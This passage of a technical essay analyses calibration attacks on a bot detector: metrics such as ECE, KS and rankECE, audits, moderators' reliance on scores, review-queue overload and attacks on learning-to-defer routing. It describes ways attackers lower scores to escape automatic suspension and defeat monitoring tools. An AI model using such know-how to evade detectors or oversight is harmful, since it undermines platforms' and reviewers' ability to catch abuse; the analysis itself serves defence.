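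A Brier score is hard to interpret without this split, because it can rise from worse calibration, worse ranking or a harder mix of accounts. For choosing which cases moderators should review, Kivlichan and colleagues proposed a "calibration AUC" instead. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction is more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one. Among flagged accounts, the wrong predictions are the innocent accounts and uncertainty rises as the score falls, so the calibration AUC equals the ordinary AUC in the table. Across all accounts, the two differ, and the calibration AUC is better suited to a review queue.

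Log loss, the negative log-likelihood used to evaluate some of the bot detectors above, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector assigned to an account's true label. An innocent account with a bot score of 0.95 has a log loss of 3.0, and one with a score of 0.9999 has a log loss of 9.2. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.90 and 1.00. Log loss is therefore a good choice if the main worry is an attacker who makes the detector extremely confident in its mistakes. However, it is also sensitive to labeling errors. If the detector gives a hundred bots a score of 0.9999 and an auditor mislabels one of them as innocent, that error accounts for nearly all of the log loss.

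### Adding up the errors in order of score

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov calibration error, or KS error, avoids bins by keeping a running total. Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, adapted it from a classical statistical test. Sort the accounts from the lowest score to the highest, let $y_j$ be 1 if account $j$ is a bot and 0 if not, and let $s_j$ be its score. Then

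$$
C_k=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-s_j),\qquad \mathrm{KS}=\max_k|C_k|
$$

When the 400 bots lower their scores, the 600 accounts at 0.60 include 520 bots, but the scores of all 600 add up to only 360. The cumulative difference between bots and scores rises to 160/1000, or 0.16. The 400 accounts at 0.95 then reduce it to 0.14. The KS error is the largest cumulative difference, 0.16.

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a running total, so when somebody raises the scores of innocent accounts, the KS error is only 0.05 although the ECE is 0.12. The lower group brings the total up to 0.048, and the upper group brings it down to −0.028. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) also describes the Kuiper error, the distance between the highest and lowest points of the running total, which is 0.076 here. It equals the largest total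 error over any unbroken range of scores. This suits a platform well, because "everything above 0.95" and "everything from 0.50 to 0.95" are both such ranges.

The same cancellation appears in the experiments of Obadinma and colleagues. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the random confidence attack produced a higher ECE than the underconfidence attack (0.558 versus 0.540) but a lower KS error (0.461 versus 0.479). The random attack moves confidences in both directions, so more of its errors cancel.

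Calibration measures can also miss a large loss of accuracy. The pictures from the white-box attack lowered the accuracy and confidence of Obadinma and colleagues' combined classifier by about the same amount, so its KS error barely changed, from 0.015 to 0.014.

### What ECE misses

ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. In the swap attack, the ECE is 0.16 if the scores 0.60 and 0.95 fall in separate bins. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the average score and the share of bots are both 0.88, so the ECE is 0. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues warn that this fairly arbitrary choice lets an analyst "fudge results", deliberately or not, which is a particular problem if regulators want a common standard.

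*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that, with an unlimited sample, binning can hide calibration error but never add to it. For any set of bins, there is a population in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. Kumar and colleagues also saw this effect in practice when they recalibrated an image classifier with Platt scaling and tested it on 25,000 ImageNet pictures. With the usual 15 bins, the calibration error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed it was at least twice that.

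Expected calibration error (ECE) can miss miscalibration because errors within a bin can cancel out. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives an example of a bin in which half the cases score 0.35 and half score 0.65. If 50% of each half are positive, every score is off by 0.15, but the average score of 0.50 matches the positive rate, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that when one model has a lower ECE than another, it is hard to tell whether it is better calibrated or more of its errors cancel out.

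Bin edges rarely match a platform's thresholds, either. With 15 equal bins between 0 and 1, the top bin runs from about 0.933 to 1. A bot whose score drops from 0.96 to 0.94 stays in the same bin. If every account in the bin did this, the ECE would change by at most 0.02, but all of them would escape automatic suspension in the example pipeline. Placing a bin edge at each action threshold would solve this problem.

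Small samples cause the opposite error, because chance makes a calibrated detector look miscalibrated. If a bin holds $n_m$ accounts with a score of $p$, and the detector is perfectly calibrated, the average gap that chance alone produces is roughly

$$
\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi\,n_m}}
$$

If an auditor labels 100 flagged accounts with scores spread evenly over ten bins between 0.5 and 1, a perfectly calibrated detector will have a measured expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.10 on average. Bringing this down to about 0.01 takes 10,000 accounts. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) ran a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated model tested on 200 cases, and the measured ECE was consistently large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE is least reliable for distinguishing a well-calibrated detector from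 one whose calibration is slightly damaged.

The last weakness of ECE is that averaging over all accounts can hide large errors on a few. If an attacker manipulates 2% of accounts and leaves them with a gap of 0.4 between score and frequency, those accounts contribute at most 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.008, to the overall ECE. Chance can easily produce a change of that size. The ECE of 0.18 in the table covers only the flagged accounts. It falls to 0.009 if we add the 19,000 well-calibrated innocent ones.

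*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also points out that one wildly wrong prediction may hardly affect ECE, because ECE compares averages. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) addresses dilution in detectors of prompt injection, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a language model. It separately measures how confident the detectors are when they miss an attack. A bot detector's owner could do the same for missed bots, or calculate calibration separately for new accounts, each language and each country. Lane describes a diagram that splits the cases in each bin into two groups with accuracies as different as possible, to expose errors that cancel out.

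A low or falling ECE doesn't rule out an attack. The overconfidence attack slightly lowered ResNet-50's ECE on Caltech-101. It also lowered the ECE of Obadinma and colleagues' vision transformer on all three image datasets, including a drop from 0.137 to 0.081 on Caltech-101.

### Better estimators, and an assumption that attackers can break

Statisticians have proposed several fixes. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased results than bins of equal width. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived the number of bins that minimizes their bound on the bias. Kumar and colleagues recommended an estimator from weather forecasting that subtracts the error expected from chance, and proved that it needs far fewer labelled cases when there are many bins. *V-ECE* (2026) learns a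 correction from one set of cases and measures how much it helps on another, so that noise in the correction can't inflate the result.

Roelofs and colleagues also proposed their own estimator, ECE-sweep, which increases the number of equal-sized bins as long as the share of correct predictions rises from each bin to the next. They used ECE-sweep and ordinary ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for ten image classifiers. ECE-sweep led them to the best method for seven of the classifiers, and ordinary ECE for three.

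ECE-sweep assumes that accuracy rises with confidence and treats any exception as sampling noise. That is reasonable for an ordinary model, but an attack can reverse the relationship. After the swap, all the accounts at 0.60 are bots, compared with 85% of those at 0.95. Even two bins would violate the assumption, so ECE-sweep would go back to one bin and report an error of 0. An estimator that is better in normal conditions can therefore be worse under attack.

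No estimator of calibration error can work without assumptions. A detector with continuous scores almost never gives two accounts exactly the same score, so nobody can observe how often accounts with a score of 0.8137 are bots. In principle, that share could change sharply from each score to the next. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state that if the detector's scores cover an interval around some value $c$, then for any estimator of the squared calibration error there are populations on which its average result is wrong by at least about $c(1-c)/2$, however large the sample. This bound is 0.125 at $c=0.5$.

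Their alternative, rankECE, sorts the accounts by score and compares neighbours:

$$
\widehat{\mathrm{rankECE}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}(y_j-s_j)(y_{j+1}-s_{j+1})
$$

The measure multiplies the errors of neighbouring accounts, which have nearly the same score. If the detector is calibrated at that score, the errors are independent and average zero, so the products cancel over many pairs. If both scores are too low, the errors tend to be positive together, and the products add up. The measure needs no bins, and its expected value is never higher than the true squared calibration error. It can be too low if calibration changes erratically between neighbouring scores, but bots that pile up just below an action threshold would add only one or two abrupt changes.

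Chatterjee and Barber also give a test for whether a detector is perfectly calibrated. We can apply it to the example if we ignore that many accounts there have identical scores. With 500 labelled accounts and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the test counts rankECE as evidence of miscalibration if it exceeds a cutoff. After the 400 bots lower their scores, the cutoff is 0.037 and the expected rankECE is about 0.044, so the test would detect the attack more often than not. For the swap, the cutoff is 0.025 and the expected rankECE is about 0.040. Comparing the average score with the share of bots would detect the first attack with far fewer accounts, but could never detect the swap.

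A measure that is easy to estimate isn't necessarily useful for decisions. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that a truly low ECE would guarantee good decisions, but that in many practical cases nobody can estimate it. They propose measuring calibration over intervals of scores, which can be estimated and also protects decisions based on a threshold. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) extends the guarantee to any decision-maker who relies on the probabilities. Intervals are enough for the example pipeline because it only compares scores with two thresholds.

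### Watching the scores without labels

Labeling accounts is slow and expensive, but a platform already has the classifier's scores. When the 400 bots lower their scores, the average score among flagged accounts drops from 0.88 to 0.74. The platform could notice this drop within hours, long before the accounts had been labeled.

Innocent changes can shift the scores in the same way as an attack. Suppose a different mix of accounts joins the platform, and the detector correctly gives 400 of them a score of 0.95 and 600 a score of 0.60. The distribution of scores is exactly the same as after the attack, with the same average of 0.74, but 740 of the accounts are bots instead of 880, and the detector is perfectly calibrated. Only labels can distinguish the two situations. The swap, by contrast, leaves the whole distribution unchanged while precision falls from 95% to 85%. A shift in scores is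 therefore a reason to collect labels quickly, and a stable distribution is only weak evidence that the detector is still working well.

An alarm on individual cases has similar limits. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) tests one for text classifiers. The defender collects inputs known to be clean and sets the threshold so that no more than a chosen share of them, say 5%, set off the alarm. With 999 clean inputs, the threshold is the 950th smallest value of 1 minus the confidence, and any input with a higher value sets off the alarm. As the title indicates, confidence often differed between hijacked and clean inputs, but not reliably enough to block the attacks.

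In the example, this alarm would never go off. A fifth of the original accounts already have a confidence of only 0.60, so a threshold that leaves 95% of them unflagged can't flag accounts at that level. The 400 bots that drop to 0.60 therefore don't stand out from the accounts already there. An underconfidence attack is easiest to hide where uncertainty is already common, which for a bot detector is the review band.

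### Detecting the manipulated inputs themselves

Some security tools check the input for traces of tampering instead of using the confidence score. Obadinma and colleagues tested three of them on ResNet-50. One estimates local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how the points near an input are arranged inside the network. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far an input lies from the training examples of the nearest class. The third, SpectralDefense, checks the picture for unusual frequencies. The table gives each tool's AUC, in percent, for separating altered pictures from clean ones on CIFAR-100 under black-box attacks. An AUC of 50 is no better than guessing.

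| Tool | Ordinary evasion | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 90.1 | 54.2 | 63.9 | 54.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.8 | 90.2 | 78.1 | 89.4 |
| SpectralDefense | 100 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 71.6 |

Every tool did worse against the label-preserving attacks, and local intrinsic dimensionality became almost useless against two of them. A plausible reason is that attacks that stop short of the decision boundary leave fainter traces. But against white-box attacks on traffic signs, no tool's AUC fell below 87.

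Even 90 is less useful than it sounds if attacks are rare. The Mahalanobis tool correctly classified 80.5% of the pictures in the underconfidence test. If a similar tool for accounts were right 80.5% of the time on both manipulated and ordinary accounts, and 1% of accounts were manipulated, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. SpectralDefense has no obvious equivalent for accounts, since an account has no spatial frequencies. The other two examine a network's internal values and could in principle work on a neural bot detector, but Obadinma and colleagues tested them only on images.

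Attackers can also target the tools that detect attacks. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) alters text so that the detection tool raises an alarm while the classifier still gives the right answer. People who see enough of these false alarms may stop trusting the tool. A simple defence that uses the classifier's confidence restored detection accuracy to as much as 80%. But a label-preserving attack corrupts that confidence, so an attacker could try to combine the two attacks.

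### Audits with random samples and blind labels

The most dependable check is to draw a fresh random sample of accounts from each range of scores and label them by hand. Moderators' ordinary decisions aren't a substitute, because they mostly concern accounts in the review band and cover suspended accounts only when the owner appeals. Owners who appeal are not a random sample of those suspended.

The people who label the sample should not see the score. If they do, the audit partly measures whether they agree with the detector. Suppose that 10% of suspended accounts are innocent, as after the 400 bots escape, and that reviewers who see a score of 0.95 mislabel half of those innocent accounts as bots. The measured precision will be 95%, the same as before the attack. Knowing that an account was suspended can also sway reviewers, so the auditor should mix accounts from all score ranges in one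 queue.

The size of the sample follows from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, $p(1-p)$. To estimate a share $p$ to within a margin $d$ with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

$$
n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}=\frac{3.84\times0.95\times0.05}{0.02^2}\approx 456
$$

accounts for a precision of 95% and a margin of 2 percentage points. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many, about 1,825. These figures assume that the platform has many more suspended accounts than the auditor samples.

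Evasion is much easier to detect in the review band than among suspended accounts. In a random sample of 50 accounts from the review band, an auditor would expect to find 30 bots before the attack and 43 after it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. In a sample of 50 suspended accounts, the expected number of innocent ones would rise only from 2.5 to 5, which could easily be due to chance. Platforms should audit suspensions to protect innocent users, but a platform that audits only suspensions will be slow to notice that bots are escaping.

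Sampling each range of scores separately, then weighting the results by the number of accounts in each range, is more efficient than taking a single random sample of the whole platform. If one account in 20 is flagged, a random sample of 456 contains only about 23 flagged accounts. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues note that their running-total measures also work with weighted samples. Lane describes estimating the uncertainty of the result by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the labelled accounts, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the measure each time.

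Audits can also serve people outside the company. Rabanser considers a case where the manipulator is the model's owner, who makes the model artificially uncertain about certain people to deny them a service while keeping its accuracy high. The proposed defence combines a calibration audit with cryptographic proof that the audited model is the one in use.

All of this assumes that auditors can recognize a bot. Suppose they mislabel 3% of bots as genuine accounts and 3% of genuine accounts as bots. A true precision of 95% will then appear as 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03, or 92.3%, which is outside the 2-point margin, and a larger sample won't correct the error. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) studies how to estimate ECE when every label may be wrong but each case has several. An audit can therefore gain more from second and third opinions on the same accounts than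 from adding more accounts.

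## How a wrong confidence score changes a reviewer's judgement

Auditors can hide a detector's score from the people who label their samples. But moderators working through the ordinary queue may see it, so a manipulated score can influence the decision meant to correct it. In the example of 1,000 flagged accounts, 400 bots lower their scores, which raises the share of bots in the review band from 60% to 87%, but each account there still shows a score of 0.60.

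A moderator who takes that number at face value will be too lenient. Suppose she combines the score *s* with what she finds in the account, using Bayes' rule:

$$
\text{odds that the account is a bot}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times L
$$

Here $L$ is how many times likelier her findings are for a bot than for a human. If she suspends only when she is 95% sure, she needs odds of 19. Starting from 0.60, or odds of 1.5, she needs findings with an $L$ of about 12.7. Starting from the true share of 87%, or odds of 6.5, she would need only 2.9. She will therefore clear many bots that she would have suspended with an accurate score. (The formula treats her findings as independent of the score, which is only roughly true, since both come from the same account.)

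How far this happens in practice depends on whether people notice that a score is wrong and how much weight they give it.

### Following a number that is too high or too low

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with photographs instead of accounts. Online, 126 participants judged whether each picture showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The "AI" was a script that was right 70% of the time for everyone, compared with 65% for people working alone. Its average confidence was 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest. Each person did ten practice pictures, answered a survey and then did 30 more pictures, without learning which answers were right.

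Most people with a miscalibrated AI thought its confidence was about right. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised the problem, which is less than the third expected from guessing randomly among the three survey options. The groups also trusted their AIs about equally. These results are not surprising, because ten pictures without feedback give almost no information about calibration. Even with feedback, a person who expected eight right answers from the AI would have seen seven.

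| AI's average confidence | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | Did not switch to the AI's answer when it was right | Gain in accuracy from seeing the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

The 83% must include people who had already chosen the right answer, so it is not the share of correct advice that people rejected. With the calibrated AI, people switched to a correct answer 27% of the time. About 35% of first answers were wrong, so if the 27% covered only those, switching could have raised accuracy by at most about 9 points (0.35 × 0.27), but accuracy rose by 11.9 points. If 65% of first answers were right on the pictures the AI got right, then people who disagreed with a correct AI kept their wrong answer roughly a quarter of the time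 when it was calibrated and half the time when it was underconfident.

People accepted more wrong answers from the overconfident AI, but no more right ones. With the underconfident AI, they missed right answers without accepting fewer wrong ones. An underconfidence attack on a bot detector could have the same effect on moderators. The calibration gap in the running example is 27 points, compared with 10 in this experiment.

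### Warning people about the score

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people at the start whether their AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback after each practice picture. The share who recognized the miscalibration rose to 76% for the underconfident AI and 74% for the overconfident one, so about a quarter still got it wrong after being told.

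The warning didn't improve people's results. With the overconfident AI, warned people accepted wrong answers 32% of the time instead of 41%, but they also failed to switch to correct answers 80% of the time instead of 73%. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 without the warning. With the underconfident AI, the gains were 7.0 points with the warning and 6.5 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. People with a calibrated AI still gained much more, 12.5 points.

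The reason seems to be that people who trusted the confidence figures less also trusted the answers less. Average trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, although the AI was equally accurate in both. Trust in the underconfident AI also fell, from 5.0 to 4.4, which is more surprising because the warning implied that this AI was more accurate than its confidence suggested. Li and colleagues think people may judge an AI as they would a coworker, whose hesitancy can look like a lack of skill. The warning's wording may also have contributed, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

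A platform that tells moderators "scores may be unreliable this week" could therefore make them discount reliable scores along with unreliable ones. Giving them a corrected score would be better, if the platform has one.

### Anchoring and automation bias among experts

Professionals might be harder to mislead than amateurs judging city photographs, but psychologists describe two biases that could still affect them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking it, and anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to a number one has just seen.

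Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured both in 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images, they had only ten seconds. Leaving out a constant, their final estimates followed the pattern

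$$
\text{final estimate}\approx 0.55\times\text{own earlier estimate}+0.44\times\text{AI's estimate}
$$

If moderators weighed scores the same way, reducing a bot's score from 0.95 to 0.60 would lower a moderator's own estimate by 0.44 × 0.35, or about 0.15. A moderator who would have been 92% sure the account was a bot would be 77% sure. A platform that wants moderators to be 95% certain before suspending an account would miss some suspensions, even if its moderators examined every account carefully.

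Giving an adviser nearly half the weight is sensible if the adviser is about as good as you are. But the experts moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was poor, though less than when it was good. The time limit raised the weight they gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48, which is worrying for moderation, where decisions are quick. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

The AI's help reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12, but it didn't always improve their decisions. A common genetic test requires at least 25% tumour cells, and the experts moved across that line to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 estimates. In 29 of these, the change corrected a mistake, and in 38 it turned a correct judgement into a wrong one. The time limit didn't make such reversals more common, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points instead of 19.

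The 38 reversals are 7% of all estimates, within the 6–11% range found in earlier medical studies. The 7% figure understates how persuasive bad advice is, because the total includes cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

The effort a decision takes also affects a reviewer's judgement. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People marked fewer figures as wrong if they then had to type in the right one. Overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also made fewer unnecessary corrections. Moderators could face a similar imbalance in effort if suspending an account means filling in a form and clearing it takes one click. A score that is too low would give them a reason to choose the easier option.

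People checked the AI's next seven figures about equally well whether its first three were all right or all wrong. Those who were sceptical of AI beforehand caught more errors, while a bonus for accuracy had no clear effect. Checkers caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of errors that required understanding the task's rules. The experiment displayed no confidence scores, so it shows how people check an AI's suggestions in general, not how they react to a probability.

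### A hotline where staff overrode wrong scores

Some professionals do resist bad scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. A computer model gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and the researchers later compared these with recalculated ones.

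Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the rest. The results supported their judgement: more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Staff were worse at discounting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale, where a supervisor had to approve any decision not to investigate. Staff investigated 66% of the calls under this rule, but only 57% of those that were there only because of the fault.

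The staff may have given their own information enough weight without realising that a score was wrong. They could hear the caller and look up the correct records, and they had made these decisions for years without a score. Most of the errors in the scores were also small.

The fault at the hotline corrupted the score but left the underlying records intact, whereas a bot operator lowers the score by changing the account that the moderator will examine. If a language model has rewritten the bot's posts, the moderator reads the rewritten versions, but the posts may still reveal the bot if the operator has only changed whom it follows. Human review is therefore most useful when the operator has changed only evidence that the moderator doesn't rely on.

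### Experiments with moderators and bot-spotters

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 professional moderators from Snapchat each judge 2,400 posts, at an average of about 18 seconds per post. The moderators saw a third of the posts with no explanation, a third with the rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with the offending words marked and labelled. To imitate a fallible detector, the researchers made 10% of the posts ones that broke no rule, and gave wrong explanations for another 10% that did break one.

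The explanations didn't significantly change the professional moderators' accuracy, even when the explanations were wrong. Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which wrong explanations could change crowd workers' minds about whether a post was hateful. The professionals may have been harder to sway partly because they paid little attention to the explanations. When the explanation was just the text of a rule, 80% looked at it only when in doubt and 12% ignored it. Explanations that marked the offending words made them 1.3 seconds faster per post.

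This is encouraging, but judging a hateful post in 18 seconds is easier than judging whether an account is a bot. The words of the post are usually all the evidence a moderator needs, while signs of automation may be spread over months of activity. An explanation is also easier to check than a score, because a moderator can see whether the marked words are offensive but can't tell whether a score of 0.60 should have been 0.87. *BiasX* (2023), another experiment on toxic posts, also varied the explanations people saw rather than scores.

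*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2020) examined real decisions by Wikipedia's moderators, who can see which edits an algorithm has flagged as suspect. A flag made them more likely to reverse an edit, especially one by an established editor. It also made others less likely to undo the moderator's decision. The flags may have improved the decisions, or they may have made them look better justified, in which case a wrong flag would be harder to correct on appeal.

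The evidence on how people judge accounts comes from members of the public. In *Duped by Bots*, people sorting 50 Twitter profiles into humans and bots were only modestly good at it and leaned towards "human". An attack that lowers bots' scores would push people further towards that answer. *Improving Social Bot Detection Through Aid And Training* (Kenny et al., 2023) found that showing people a bot score improved their judgements and made them less overconfident. However, the study estimated which profiles were bots from agreement among three algorithms. If algorithms make the same mistakes, a score could appear to help people when it is leading them to repeat those mistakes.

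Moderators would probably show the same main effect that Li and colleagues found, but not at the same size. Moderators who rarely learn whether they were right have no better way of noticing miscalibration than people looking at city photographs. Moderators also work in haste, which should make them rely on the score more, and have a lot of experience, which should make them rely on it less. None of these experiments tested haste and experience together with a manipulated score.

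### Should moderators see the score at all?

If a score can mislead moderators, a platform could use it to choose cases for review without showing it to them. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing this. An online retailer automatically approved purchases with low fraud scores, rejected those with high scores and sent the rest to analysts, much like the example pipeline. Three of the analysts judged 500 past purchases from this middle group without the score and another 500 with it.

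| | Score hidden | Score visible |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were correct | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Legitimate purchases wrongly flagged | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Fraudulent purchases caught | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Cases passed to a senior analyst | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Average time per case | 79 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Possible revenue lost through mistakes | 9.5% | 8.9% |

The analysts were faster and more accurate with the score, but the benefits are smaller than they look. About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time. The analysts' accuracy rose because they approved more purchases, not because they caught more fraud, and the change in lost revenue was not statistically significant. The times appear to include a ten-minute penalty for each case an analyst escalated. If so, about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from escalating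 fewer cases. All three analysts worked without the score first, so practice may also explain part of the improvement.

An earlier study with the same analysts found that scores made them faster but much less accurate. Half of the purchases in that study were fraudulent, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that this unfamiliar proportion may have confused the analysts. An attack can also change the proportion of bots in a moderation queue, so moderators who are used to 60% bots may misjudge a queue with 87%, even if they never see a score.

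The analysts also didn't act on their doubts about bad information. When the researchers added explanations based on irrelevant details, such as the seconds in a purchase's time stamp, the analysts rated the information as much worse but didn't pass more cases to a senior colleague. A moderator who distrusts a score may similarly keep handling cases the same way.

Medical evidence on displaying confidence is mixed. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI's help. When the AI's confidence was below 90%, they trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no confidence figure. Higher confidence did not significantly increase their trust, contrary to the paper's abstract. Images that the AI is unsure about may also be harder for people,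 so the figure itself may not have caused the extra caution.

The study also reports that high confidence reduced diagnostic accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, but it lists a fall of 8.7 points with low confidence as statistically insignificant. Two estimates from the same model are unlikely to differ so much in precision, so the claim that high confidence caused overreliance needs better evidence.

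Confidence displays have mixed results partly because people also consider how sure they are themselves. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, helped people match their self-confidence to their actual accuracy. People then rejected good advice from an AI less often and performed better, but they accepted bad advice just as often. Giving moderators feedback on their own accuracy could therefore reduce the harm from scores that are too low more than the harm from scores that are too high.

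Some researchers argue that an AI should sometimes display deliberately wrong confidence. Li and colleagues cite two papers that propose adjusting an AI's confidence to suit its users. This could help if people give good advice too little weight. In research that Rosbach and colleagues review, people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate, when 50% would often have been best. Suppose a moderator puts the chance that an account is a bot at 0.50 and an accurate detector puts it at 0.80. If moving halfway is best, she should end up at 0.65, but moving 30% of the way takes her only to 0.59. Displaying 1.00 instead of 0.80 would bring her to 0.65.

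If a moderator already gives the score half the weight, the same exaggeration would push their estimate to 0.75, which is too high. Exaggeration therefore helps only if the classifier's underlying estimate is good and the designers know how much each person discounts it. It also makes the displayed number useless as a probability. In Li and colleagues' experiment, raising the AI's confidence by ten points for everyone made people's decisions worse.

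Li and colleagues acknowledge that a platform could hide an unreliable score, but object that this would lose the benefits of showing uncertainty. Their experiments can't show whether hiding the score would be better, because every participant saw one. Participants made a decision before seeing the score and still followed scores that were wrong, so the compromise of asking moderators to decide first may not be enough.

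A platform could test whether the score sways moderators by hiding it in a random half of cases and checking a sample of decisions from both halves. Any influence would matter beyond the individual cases, because systems like Meta's learn from reviewers' decisions. If a low score persuades a moderator to clear a bot, the system then learns from her decision that the low score was right.

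## What happens to the review queue and to flagged accounts

A moderator can correct a wrong score only if she reviews the account. Suppose the platform in the example of 1,000 flagged accounts has enough moderators to review only 200 accounts a day, the number it originally sent them. After 400 bots lower their scores, 600 accounts need review, and 400 of them are still waiting at the end of the day.

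### A longer queue with the same innocent people in it

The 80 innocent accounts used to make up 40% of the queue and now make up 13%. All 600 accounts show a score of 0.60, so the score can't help moderators decide which to check first. The table assumes that moderators pick accounts at random and never make a mistake.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts sent to review | 200 | 600 |
| Accounts reviewed that day | 200 | 200 |
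| Bots found by moderators | 120 | 173 |
| Innocent accounts cleared | 80 | 27 |
| Bots still waiting | 0 | 347 |
| Innocent accounts still waiting | 0 | 53 |
| Bots suspended in total, including automatically | 880 | 533 |

The platform as a whole suspends 347 fewer bots, even though the share of reviews that find a bot rises from 60% to 87%. A manager who judges the team by that share would think things had improved.

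If the same thing happens every day, the backlog after ten days is 4,000 accounts, or 20 days of work. If accounts stay active while they wait, the bots among them keep operating. If the platform restricts them until a moderator decides, innocent people lose access to their accounts for weeks.

The wrong scores also make extra moderators look like a poor investment. Suppose again that a wrongful suspension is 19 times as bad as a missed bot, and that the expense of a review is half as bad as a missed bot. If an account is scored as 60% likely to be a bot, the best choice without a review is to leave it alone, with an expected loss of 0.60 missed bots. A review would therefore reduce the expected loss by 0.60 − 0.50, or 0.10. At the true probability of 87%, it would reduce the loss by 0.37. If a platform trusts its scores, it will underestimate the value of a review by a factor of more than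 three.

Software can shorten the queue instead. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes using large language models to remove some content from review queues when the company is highly confident that it breaks no rule. This frees moderators for harder cases, but it also gives attackers a second score to manipulate. If an operator can craft a post that the language model rates as harmless with high enough confidence, no moderator will see it, even if the first detector flagged it.

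### Attacks on the choice between software and people

The example pipeline uses fixed thresholds to decide which cases go to people. Other systems learn this decision from data, an approach called learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give content moderation at Facebook as an example of software that handles the easy cases and leaves the rest to people. Their system has a classifier, which predicts the label, and a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or a human expert should handle the case. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to hand case $x$ to the expert when

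$$
\max_y P(Y=y\mid x)\;\le\; P(M=Y\mid x)
$$

Here $Y$ is the true label and $M$ is the expert's answer. The left side is the confidence of an ideal, perfectly calibrated classifier, and the right side is the chance that the expert is right. If moderators are right about 90% of similar accounts, the software should decide only when its confidence is above 0.90. When a system compares these two numbers directly, an underconfidence attack sends easy cases to moderators, and an overconfidence attack keeps difficult cases from reaching them.

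*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on the rejector, the component that assigns each case to a model or one of several experts. The untargeted attack sends a case to an unsuitable decision-maker, and the targeted attack sends it to a particular one. An attacker might want to overload an expert or send cases to a partner who charges for each one.

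The main test used small images from CIFAR-100 and three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94% of the time on certain categories, though the third expert covered only a few categories. The table shows the whole system's accuracy with standard routing and with a version that Montreuil and colleagues designed to resist attack.

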